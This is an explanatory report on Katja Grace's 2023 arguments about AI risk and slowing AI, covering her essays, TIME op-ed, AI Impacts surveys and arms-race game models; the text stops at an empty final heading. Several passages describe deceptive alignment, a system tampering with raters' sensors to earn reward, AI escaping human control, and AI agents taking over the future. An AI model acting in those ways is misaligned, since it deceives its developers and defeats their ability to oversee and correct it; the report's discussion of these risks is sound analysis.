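# Katja Grace's public case for slowing AI, 2023

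## Who is Katja Grace, and where did she speak about AI in 2023?

Katja Grace is a researcher and blogger in Berkeley, California, who studies when advanced artificial intelligence might arrive and what it might do to the world. She co-founded and leads research at AI Impacts, a small project known for its surveys of AI researchers. In 2022 she wrote two long essays, one on whether AI threatens humanity and one on whether people should try to slow it down. In 2023, when chatbots had put AI in the daily news, she took both arguments to a wider public, mainly through an opinion piece in TIME magazine and a long podcast interview.

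Grace grew up in an abandoned town in Tasmania and took a degree in human ecology and science communication, according to London Futurists' *AI Impacts survey*, a podcast episode about her later work. On her first day in America, in 2008, she met Anna Salamon, a stranger who had agreed to look after her for a couple of days in Oakland. Salamon explained the risk from AI and told her to drop what she was doing and work on it. Grace was not convinced at first and said she would think about it. She told this story to an Oakland audience in 2023 at the start of her talk *Will AI end everything?*, which she presented as an update on her thinking.

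### AI Impacts and its questions

Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. It has always been small, and in October 2023 it listed four full-time staff besides Grace. It was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. The two had been linked from the start. MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015) records that Grace was a part-time MIRI researcher when a donor paid for a better version of the project's website. Donors to AI Impacts still sent their cheques to MIRI, and AI Impacts warned them that it did not yet have all the money it needed for 2023.

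Grace called the project "pretty separate" from its host, MIRI, in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*, a June 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Her writing supports this, since one of the main arguments for AI doom that she disputes comes from MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. It would therefore be wrong to read her as MIRI's spokeswoman.

AI Impacts tries to answer questions that bear on decisions people must make now. Having seven years to prepare for human-level AI is very different from having seventy, as MIRI put it in 2015, and a transition that takes a week is very different from one that takes a decade. Nobody can look up the answers to such questions, so the staff break each one into smaller questions that can be answered. On Hear This Idea, Grace gave the example of whether Eli Whitney's cotton gin was a great leap over earlier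 gins or a modest improvement. The answer is one data point on how often technologies improve in jumps, which is evidence on whether AI will. The project has also run workshops where people write concrete stories about how AI might develop and then criticize the implausible parts of one another's stories, although Grace admitted that the writing tends to crowd out the criticism.

The surveys have brought the project most of its attention. Grace was lead author of the first, whose results appeared as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and she has never overstated their value. *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports her view that the researchers' guesses about dates are only weak evidence.

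Three terms from this work recur in Grace's 2023 talks and writing. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Grace told her Oakland audience that people often talk about both and that she thought they were closely related. She was mostly interested in the second, meaning whether humans will get to bring about the good things they hope for in the long run or AI will take that choice away. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. High-level machine intelligence is the surveys' term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding roles such as jury service that require being human.

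### Two essays that pull in different directions

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), dated 31 August, Grace sets out the standard argument that superhuman AI would probably end in catastrophe and lists the gaps she sees in it. AI Impacts (2022) described the essay on its blog as "Sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument for AI risk." In *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), dated 22 December, she argues that people who fear AI have been dismissing the idea of slowing it down without serious thought.

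Grace weakens the grounds for alarm in the first essay, then asks people in the second to consider a response that would require sacrifices and makes sense only if there are grounds for alarm. Someone who read both could fairly ask which one she believes.

She can hold both positions because she claims less in each essay than its title might suggest. In the first, she writes that a gap in the argument "is not necessarily unfillable", and she may even expect that somebody can fill it. In the second, she says she has no strong view on whether anyone should slow any AI research. She argues that the first-pass answer should be "probably", and that people should do a decent amount of thinking before they say no. Doubting an argument for disaster also doesn't rule disaster out. In 2023 she put the chance at close to one in five, which is high enough to make delay worth discussing.

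In both essays, Grace also complained about how people reason. In August she objected to people who notice some pressure toward AI systems with goals of their own and then treat it as overwhelming. In December she objected to people who notice the economic pressure to build AI and conclude that nobody can resist it. Both times she wanted to know how strong the pressure was, and she suspected that no one had checked.

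### From a podcast reply to the pages of TIME

The second essay began as Grace's side of an argument with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had published a post, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, giving reasons for disliking the idea. Grace answered him in an interview with Michaël Trazzi on the podcast The Inside View, dated 16 September 2022 in TYPE III AUDIO's *Katja Grace*, a catalogue of her recordings. She was already asking there whether the competition to build AI was an arms race. Alexander linked to the interview and said he was not sure she actually disagreed with him, according to Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*. The people in this conversation had worried about AI for years, and few others followed it.

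OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more powerful GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. Grace also signed it. Her December essay, written for people already inside the debate, now dealt with a question that newspapers were covering.

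Grace's first recorded appearance of 2023 was a talk in Oakland, *Will AI end everything? A guide to guessing*, at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The recording came out on 7 April. Grace estimated the chance of doom step by step and arrived at 19%, but told the audience not to give the figure much weight because she might change it the next day. She cared more that her listeners make their own guesses. She argued that if everyone defers to everyone else, a community can end up holding a belief that hardly anyone has examined. She also said that people find it easier to work on a problem, and to spot useful things to do about it, when they understand for themselves why it is a problem. The comment she heard most often afterwards was that the talk had made people feel able to think the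 matter through without deferring.

Grace's estimate of the risk from AI was reported more widely than her warning about that estimate. On 1 May the Philippine broadcaster ABS-CBN News carried a Kyodo News article by Lam (2023), *Do AI bots like ChatGPT threaten humanity if left unchecked?*, written from a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Japan. Lam reported that Grace saw a 19 percent chance of human extinction through a failure to control AI. In Oakland she had applied the number to "doom" more broadly, including a future in which people survive but no longer decide what happens. Lam quoted her as saying the biggest risk was that AI systems would soon be as good at "making decisions about everything" as they already were at Go or chess, and would use that skill for ends contrary to human welfare. Lam also quoted Satoshi Kurihara, who chaired the ethics committee of the Japanese Society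 for Artificial Intelligence and held that AI was still only a tool and that "it is humans who will destroy humankind."

### The extinction statement and the op-ed

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The chief executives of the three leading AI companies at the time also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledges that no leader of Meta signed, and cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's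 future.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatures on the 22-word statement. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had kept the text short so that experts who disagreed about the particular dangers or the remedies could still sign it. He said a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message." In the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said they aimed to "open up discussion" of risks that people found hard to raise.

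Few people at the leading laboratories signed the pause letter, which called for something definite. The heads of those laboratories did sign the new statement, which was brief and made no specific demands. Their signatures are good evidence that concern about extinction had reached the top of the industry, but poor evidence of any agreement on what to do. Roose remarked that it was odd to see executives call a technology a grave danger while "furiously racing" to build it faster than their competitors.

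Grace's op-ed about that oddity appeared the next day. TIME ran it as *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, and the same text also goes by the title *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023). In the second paragraph, Grace cites the extinction statement and her survey of more than 550 AI researchers from the summer before. She then says companies and countries justify pressing on by arguing that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. She answers that the AI itself may win such a contest, so rushing can be the losing move.

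Before writing for a news magazine, Grace had listed opinion pieces in her December essay among the ordinary, lawful ways to slow AI down. On Hear This Idea she gave a fuller reason. She was tempted by the idea of simply getting a lot of people to understand the situation and worry about it, because well-meaning people in different jobs hold "different levers that you can't see". She called this a speculative take. She also thought her colleagues underestimated how open the public is, because people who worry about AI for a living mostly argue with other intellectuals who have some reason to disagree. As evidence, she described a lively conversation about AI risk with a Sephora shop assistant who was showing her make-up. One conversation is weak evidence, but the 61 percent in the center's poll is consistent with her view.

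### The long interview, and what came later

Hear This Idea published its interview with Grace on 10 June. The hosts, Fin and Luca, asked her about the holes in the case for doom in the first half and about slowing AI in the second. The interview is the fullest account of her views from that year and the only one in which she defended both essays. She told them that she had no main project at the time and was mostly thinking about whether slowing AI would be good and what form it should take, since holding back the start of a training run differs from holding back the release of a finished model.

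Many more people came across her 2022 survey that spring than heard her speak. AI Impacts (2023) noted in its April to June newsletter that the survey had been cited in The Economist, in a New York Times op-ed by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and in a Politico piece calling for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. The *Media* page on Katja Grace's website lists fifteen items from 2023 under the survey, including an NBC Nightly News segment and a British government discussion paper.

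One well-known interview with Grace came after 2023. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, released *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers* on its podcast on 14 March 2024. The interview was mainly about a newer survey, with 2,778 respondents, that she and her colleagues had published that January, and it covered AI arms races for less than three minutes.

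## How dangerous did she think AI was, and what did her survey of researchers find?

On Hear This Idea, Grace laid out three steps in the argument for disaster that she had set out to test. First, very capable AI systems will probably have goals, meaning they will try to bring about particular things in the world. Second, those goals will probably be bad for people. Third, very smart systems with bad goals could get their way, which would be very bad.

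### Her doubts about the argument

Grace accepted that companies want AI with goals, because it is easier to give a system an objective than to plan every step and use a tool for each. But she doubted that they would pay for the dangerous kind. The danger comes mainly from utility maximizers, which score every possible outcome on one scale and always pick the action with the best expected score. Such a system has a reason to seize anything that might help, which is potentially everything. A system that books appointments only has to check a calendar and call the right person. Grace used the word "pseudo-agents" for machines that push toward a goal without maximizing anything. She placed them on a spectrum that runs from an ordinary thermostat to one that builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. She expected the market to settle short of that extreme because few customers would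 want it. In *Will AI end everything*, her Oakland talk, she compared the choice to hiring a wedding planner, who should pick the flowers but leave the family's quarrels alone, even if ending them would improve the seating plan.

One reader of the talk's transcript objected that people keep a planner's job narrow only because they expect the planner to be bad at everything else, and that they would give a wider job to someone they trusted to do it well. This is a good objection, and if it's right, the market will favor limited systems only while the systems are unreliable.

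Grace was most hopeful about the second step. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. If someone listed them all but forgot boredom, the result might be one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace answered that people make such mistakes when they list things from memory. A child drawing a face may leave out the nose, but an AI system trained on thousands of photographs almost never does. She suspected that AI could learn her values from examples better than she could write them down. She argued that it wouldn't have to learn them perfectly, either, since people's values already differ and she would probably like a future that some other person had chosen. But nobody knows how closely an AI's values would need to match a person's.

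She was less sure what to make of deception. In training, developers adjust a system's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its behavior, until it does what they want. A system that understood this might behave well only so that people would keep running it, while holding quite different goals. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Grace pointed out that training changes the weights whether or not the system pleases its developers, so good behavior doesn't by itself ensure the system's survival. The system would need to know which of two sets of changes it preferred, and to know that, it would have to understand how its own mind works. She told her Oakland audience that the argument seemed important and that she didn't understand it very well.

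She doubted the third step because she thought intelligence isn't the same as power. In the essay, she writes that a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can get drinks from across the oceans because of the society they live in. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann involved. By 2023 she was making this argument in terms of "cognitive labor", the useful thinking that goes toward a goal. She argued that an AI system with bad goals must still spend much of its thinking on the jobs people run it for, and that people will have AI tools too, some of which they can use to keep other systems in check.

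Grace also thought the argument proved too much, because the same three steps apply to corporations. A corporation can do many things that no single person can, and it pursues profit, which is not the same as human welfare. The argument would therefore imply that corporations are about to end the world, yet most people regard them as a manageable problem. She conceded on the podcast that corporations might be destroying humanity very slowly, in which case AI would help them do it faster.

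### What defenders of the argument replied

The essay drew several published replies. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* calls all three steps likely and examines her objections one at a time, because changing one's mind about any step would change the overall assessment.

Defenders can make their case without assuming that AI systems are utility maximizers. Suppose people ask an AI system to do something humanity has failed to do, such as prevent every disease. To succeed reliably, the system must find methods nobody has tried, and many of the available methods involve gathering resources or manipulating people.

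On values, defenders distinguish errors that are small everywhere from errors that are invisible in ordinary cases and enormous in rare ones. Human raters can reward only what looks good to them, so a system might learn to tamper with the sensors they rely on, and the raters would keep rewarding it. The comparison with faces has a related weakness. An AI image generator produces faces similar to those it has seen, but searching for the image that a face detector scores highest produces something that doesn't look like a face at all. Grace said on the podcast that she hadn't thought this objection through. When Luca, one of the hosts, suggested that a system might escape human control and start maximizing for its own ends, she agreed that this would be concerning.

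Grace wrote mostly about systems somewhat smarter than a person, and defenders replied that companies will keep building more powerful ones. Corporations cannot grow in the same way, because they consist of limited numbers of people who coordinate imperfectly. That is a fair answer to the comparison with corporations, but it settles less about AI, because people may also get better at supervising AI systems, with help from other AI systems. The two sides disagree about whether the systems' power or people's ability to supervise them will improve faster, and neither had measurements to settle it.

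### Why she still worried

Grace thought none of her objections was decisive. She ended her essay by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she could not see how anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely. About two weeks later, in an interview with Michaël Trazzi on The Inside View, she put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 7%. Her main reason for optimism was that people in AI safety might be wrong about how bad the situation was.

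The 19% from *Will AI end everything*, which she repeated on Hear This Idea, rests on inputs she openly said she made up. She guessed that 28% of AI thinking would belong to agents, or systems with their own goals. The agents would spend half of that on their own purposes and gain control of 20% of the thinking done by AI tools, so about 28% of all AI thinking would serve the agents' goals. If half of those goals are bad, 14% of AI thinking would serve bad ends.

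That average is a poor measure of the danger, since disaster depends on how often the bad share exceeds the good one. Grace therefore made a second model of how the quantities might vary, and in 27% of possible worlds more thinking went to bad futures than to good ones. She lowered this to about 18% because agents with different bad goals would get in one another's way, and because humans might keep other resources, such as money and property. The 18% covered only the scenario in which bad AI agents take control of the future. Her figure for doom of every kind was 19%, which leaves about one percentage point for all the other ways AI might go wrong.

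By June she thought she might raise her estimate, though she said the change "might just be visceral fear." In her estimates she had assumed people would try to make things go well, but after looking at Twitter she wondered how many would help destroy things for entertainment. The pandemic had also lowered her expectations. If she had thought about it in advance, she would have predicted that everyone would be wearing highly protective masks by the second day.

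*AI Probability Trees*, an interview that broke Grace's view into a chain of probabilities, puts the risk from AI at about 15% by 2040. She gave a 50% chance that AI tools would let a civil service department run with a hundredth of its staff. If that happened, she gave a 70% chance that agents would control most AI tools, a 90% chance that those agents would achieve their goals, and a 50% chance that the goals would be bad. The product is just under 16%, and allowing for the possibility that policy delays AI lowers it to 15%. Grace had first given a 25% chance of bad goals, which would have produced a result of about 7%, but she doubled it because the results felt too low. Because she adjusted an input until the result felt right, the calculation records her intuition and adds little evidence of its own.

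Grace's one newer reason for hope was that companies were mostly building large language models, the systems behind chatbots. She thought these probably had no goals, and that when they acted like agents they were playing a role in the text they produced. They also did better when prompted to write out their reasoning. This suggested to her that a second, hidden train of thought would be difficult for them, at least if later systems resembled those of 2023. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on both points, because companies now run language models as agents on long tasks, and researchers can compare the reasoning a model writes with what it does.

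### The 2022 survey and how people retold it

In the op-ed, Grace relied on the estimates of several hundred other people rather than her own. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), she and her colleagues emailed about 4,271 researchers, randomly selected from those who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Between June and August 2022 they received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

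Participants had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median researcher gave the worst outcome a 5% chance. The mean was 14%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, and a quarter gave it zero. On average, respondents put 50% on the two good outcomes and 31% on the two bad ones.

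In TIME Grace reported this accurately: nearly half of her respondents, she wrote, saw at least a 10% chance of "extremely bad" effects from high-level machine intelligence if people built it. (Her "more than 550" were the 559 people who answered this particular question.)

This does not show that half of AI researchers expect extinction. Someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance expects it not to happen. Extinction was also only one example of an extremely bad outcome, and respondents were told to assume the technology would arrive. The "nearly half" were about 270 people.

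Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had founded the Center for Humane Technology to campaign against the harms of social media, gave a well-known retelling of the survey's finding in their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*. They told their audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we cannot control AI. They asked whether people would board a plane if half the engineers who made it gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

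Harris and Raskin's figure matches a different question in the same survey. AI Impacts asked a random subset of participants how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so at least half gave 10% or more. But only 162 people answered, and Harris and Raskin left out the words about disempowerment. The plane comparison is also poor, because aircraft engineers can draw on test flights and crash records, whereas the researchers were guessing about a machine that nobody had built.

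### The larger survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, this time writing to around 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 replied. The results came out in January 2024 and appeared in a journal in October 2025. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes had fallen from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate from 14% to 9%.

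| What AI Impacts asked about | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence | 559 answers; median 5%; 48% gave at least 10% | 2,704 answers; median 5%; 38% gave at least 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 149 answers; median 5% | 1,321 answers; median 5%; 47% gave at least 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment through human inability to control AI | 162 answers; median 10% | 661 answers; median 10%; 51% gave at least 10% |
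| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | 655 answers; median 5%; 41% gave at least 10% |

The fall is surprising, since ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came between the two surveys. Random error on 559 answers is about four percentage points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of ten. The "nearly half" in Grace's op-ed was out of date within five months of publication. Harris and Raskin's "half" was still close to the new result, which was 51% on the question they had used.

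Other answers from the 2023 survey give only mixed support for slowing AI. AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. More than half thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. Researchers also expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than before, with their forecast for an even chance of it moving from 2060 to 2047 in a little over a year.

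### Who answered, and could they know?

Some AI researchers disliked the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI might kill everyone. The journalist Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how effective altruists promote AI safety, said that some in the field were uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk. The magazine noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism. Grace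 replied that she had written one of the best pieces against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct.

The most serious worry about any survey with a 15% response rate is that the people who reply differ from those who don't. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that the survey attracted junior people with less email to answer. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Grace addressed the broader worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, dated 31 October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit because the survey mentioned extinction. She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human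 machines, and found the same median estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment.

This is a strong reply to the charge that worried people produced the result, at least for the median. But if people who have barely thought about the question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer depends little on expertise.

The wording of the questions also matters. In 2022, the median estimate for disaster through loss of control was twice the median for disaster from AI of any kind, although the second includes the first. AI Impacts attributed this either to noise, since different people answered each question, or to the fact that a more specific story can feel more likely. The same thing happened in 2023, but the table shows that the gap is smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when a few more choose 10%.

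The wording of the questions had a far greater effect on the forecast dates. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every job by 2116. These forecasts are 69 years apart for two events that are nearly the same.

Grace and colleagues say that the researchers they surveyed are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They cite work by Karger and others, who asked several groups in 2022 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 0.38%. More recent evidence suggests that experts can also underestimate progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would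 score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. Experts who misjudge the pace of AI by years may also misjudge its dangers, in either direction.

AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are rough. Grace defends collecting them because people used to say that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. She adds that any decision to rush or regulate a technology rests on somebody's guess about the future, and that it is often better to hear the guesses of many fairly well-informed people. The first defense is stronger, and the op-ed needed only that one. The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but weak evidence of how likely one is.

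Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, and in October 2025 she said its results were coming soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a different kind of poll, from April and May 2026, which asked a standing panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and forecasters about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

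## Why did she say that AI is not an arms race?

Many people who accept that AI might be catastrophic still think slowing down would be a mistake, because somebody worse would build it first. Grace wrote the op-ed to answer them. AI Impacts summarized her answer in its newsletter: AI is probably not a situation that rewards speeding ahead, and if it is, people should try to get out of it.

### The argument in TIME

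In TIME, Grace notes that people who say "we" must not fall behind usually mean researchers in the West or the staff of one company. The rival they fear might be a Chinese lab that makes no effort to avoid large risks.

This reasoning treats AI like a classic arms race, in which two countries spend money on weapons and neither gains an advantage, so both end up poorer and no safer. Neither can stop alone, because the one that stops will lose the war.

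Grace's main objection is that one side can win an arms race by getting ahead, but with AI, she writes, "the winner may be advanced AI itself." Which side built the AI makes little difference if nobody can control it.

She then lists other things that would affect whether hurrying makes sense: how much safety people gain by going slower, how far one side's safety work protects everyone, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger rises when more parties speed up, and how others respond. She doesn't estimate any of them, so her argument shows that racing could be a mistake, which is a weaker claim than the headline's. Her own wording is also more careful, since she says that people "could be" in the opposite of a race.

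Her second claim is that even if the incentives do reward racing, the best move is to leave the game. People can do this by talking to one another, making commitments and checking that others keep them, and lobbying governments for rules and agreements.

Grace also distinguishes a company's payoff from society's. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and money may care a great deal, and talk of an arms race makes their ambition sound like a duty. This point is good, but it complicates her main claim. If the people running a lab stand to gain enough by winning, hurrying may be rational for them even when it is terrible for everyone else. In that case, explaining the danger to them won't be enough, and someone will have to change their incentives.

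She ends with an analogy she prefers to the arms race. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and everyone can get there by stepping carefully. One person thinks that sprinting might break the ice, but that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might try it. Everyone shares the danger, and each extra runner adds to it.

### The game behind the argument

Grace had worked through some simple games in her December 2022 essay, though the op-ed has no mathematics. In one, two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. This is an arms race in her sense because each side does better by building, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither built.

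She then adds a chance, *p*, that if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both lose ten units. A player who builds alone uses one unit, gains ten if the world survives and loses ten if it doesn't, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*. A player who abstains while the other builds loses ten whether the rival wins or the world is destroyed.

| Chance of disaster | Payoff to each if both build | Payoff for building alone | Payoff for abstaining against a builder | Payoff if neither builds | Best choice |
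|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any *p* | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* | −10 | 0 | Depends on *p* |
| 0 | −1 | 9 | −10 | 0 | Always build |
| 0.5 | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 | Do what the other side does |
| 1 | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 | Never build |

A player should always build below 0.45, copy the other player between 0.45 and 0.9, and never build above 0.9. Grace doesn't give these thresholds, which are calculated here from her payoffs, and she says that "all these parameters are made up."

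When the chance of disaster is in the middle range, both sides can safely choose not to build, but only if they trust each other. At a 50% chance, for example, abstaining is better only for a player who is more than 80% sure that the other will abstain too.

Grace accepts the objection that a low chance of disaster restores the arms race. Her own estimate of doom in 2023 was about one in five, well below 0.45, so a player who shared it and took these numbers literally would build.

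But in these numbers, extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes about 8%. The other switching point stays at 90%, because a rival who builds has already put the world at risk, and in this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger. If each project instead brings its own separate risk, and extinction is still a loss of 100 units, joining a racing rival is worthwhile only when the risk from each project is below about 9%. So whether racing is worthwhile depends heavily on how much the danger rises when more parties speed up, which is one item in the op-ed's list.

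### When safety work helps a rival

Grace also built a more detailed model in a spreadsheet, in which each player divides its effort between making AI more capable and making it safe. More work on capabilities raises a player's chance of finishing first, and part of each player's safety work also makes the other's AI safer.

Grace picked an example that sounds like a clear case for racing. In it, an unaligned AI system has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into capabilities and is somewhat more likely to waste a good outcome. A player who puts everything into safety goes from a 50% chance of finishing first to no chance, but half of that player's safety work carries over to the rival.

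In this model the player should still put everything into safety. The rival is then certain to win, but its AI system will be halfway to full safety, and that outcome is worth more to the player than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system.

The result depends on how much safety work carries over to the rival. Suppose utopia counts as 1, extinction counts as 0, and the remaining unaligned cases turn out as well as aligned ones. By this report's rough calculation from Grace's numbers, racing is then worth about 0.84 and full safety about 0.88. Full safety loses its advantage if less than roughly a fifth of the safety work reaches the rival. Grace's friends challenged her on this point, saying that nobody knows whether the other side will use the research.

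On Hear This Idea, Grace raised another difficulty, which is that sharing safety research could speed up a rival. The rival might be too frightened to build an AI system it doesn't know how to align, but might go ahead and take over the world once it has learned how. Grace didn't resolve this, and she says only that her models are flawed but better than the intuitions that favor racing.

### Worse values and mistaken rivals

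Grace reconstructs an argument she has had with friends. They say that even if racing will probably kill everyone, there is a small chance it won't, and in that case it matters enormously who controls the future. She asks whether foreign values are so much worse than local ones, since any humans with vast intelligence to help them would have a similar chance of creating a good world. The friends reply that a more foolish group might use AI to lock in its present values forever before thinking them through. Grace ends the exchange by saying that it seems complicated and that she is going to need paper.

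Her models can't answer this objection, because they take as inputs judgments such as how bad a rival's victory would be. Someone who thinks it would be nearly as bad as extinction still has a reason to race. She gave a better reply on the podcast, where she said that having nice people press the button doesn't help if nobody knows how to align the machine. The friends' argument works only if their side has a decent chance of succeeding at alignment.

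A rival may also race because it wrongly thinks the risk is small. Grace concedes that holding back and hoping may not make sense when you know your opponent is mistaken and racing anyway. She thinks restraint works better alongside communication. If AI really is likely to destroy the world, people in every country have the same reason to avoid it, so the task is to inform them. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and the hundred or so who replied seemed to her much like researchers in the United States. She also argues that if only fear of China keeps America from regulating AI, China is well placed to propose that both slow down.

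She doubted that China was racing very hard in any case. She said it didn't appear to be doing its best to beat America. She also seems to have said that China was regulating AI a decent amount, though the podcast's automatic transcript is garbled at that point.

### Could the United States slow down alone?

Later in the same interview, Grace made what she called "a wild proposal." She asked what would happen if America slowed down a lot without waiting for China. In ordinary diplomacy, each side promises not to rush ahead, which implies that rushing would be in its interest. A country that stopped on its own would send a credible signal, because it would be giving up too much to do so insincerely. China would see that America really believed in the danger, and might start to worry too.

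Fin, one of the hosts, wondered what would have happened if the United States had openly declined to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Grace thought the cases differed because everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does. If a country held back on AI, others would learn something about how dangerous it believes the technology is.

In her simple game, the signal works by raising China's estimate of *p*. If the estimate ends up in the middle range, China's best reply to American restraint is restraint. If it stays low, China builds anyway and America has given up its lead. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quotes a Microsoft executive who did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had. Neither Grace nor the executive offered evidence about how Chinese officials would read such a move, though misjudging it would have serious consequences.

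### How people received the op-ed

The Center for AI Safety, the organization behind the extinction statement, responded most warmly. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* retold the thin-ice story and concluded that even a selfish person should tread carefully, because companies that build AI recklessly will suffer with everyone else. It also noted that companies weren't being careful. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had celebrated the idea of an AI race while the company's Bing chatbot was threatening users. OpenAI had released plugins that let ChatGPT send emails and make purchases, days after its own head of alignment warned against a scramble to put language models everywhere.

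The newsletter advises companies to put more into safety even if profit is their only goal. This goes further than Grace did, and it omits her warning that private and social payoffs can differ. A company can profit from a rushed release for years before anyone is harmed.

*The case for slowing down AI* (Samuel, 2023), a Vox article published eleven weeks before the op-ed, included comments from Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who objected to the race story for a different reason than Grace. According to CSET's summary, Toner argued that an arms race implies that whoever reaches the finish line first wins, and that AI doesn't work like that. If there is no finish line, a few months' delay matters little. Grace worries that there may be one, and that the AI will win when somebody crosses it.

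ChinaTalk's *AI Race*, which argues that the United States has to compete, also distinguishes races with a clear finish line and permanent results from open-ended ones. The view that AI is the first kind of race prevailed in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT, the ideas spread in policy circles that very powerful AI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. American policy came to center on slowing China by restricting its supply of chips. The idea of lasting dominance assumes that the first builder will control what it has built, which Grace had disputed in TIME.

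### The Trojan horse

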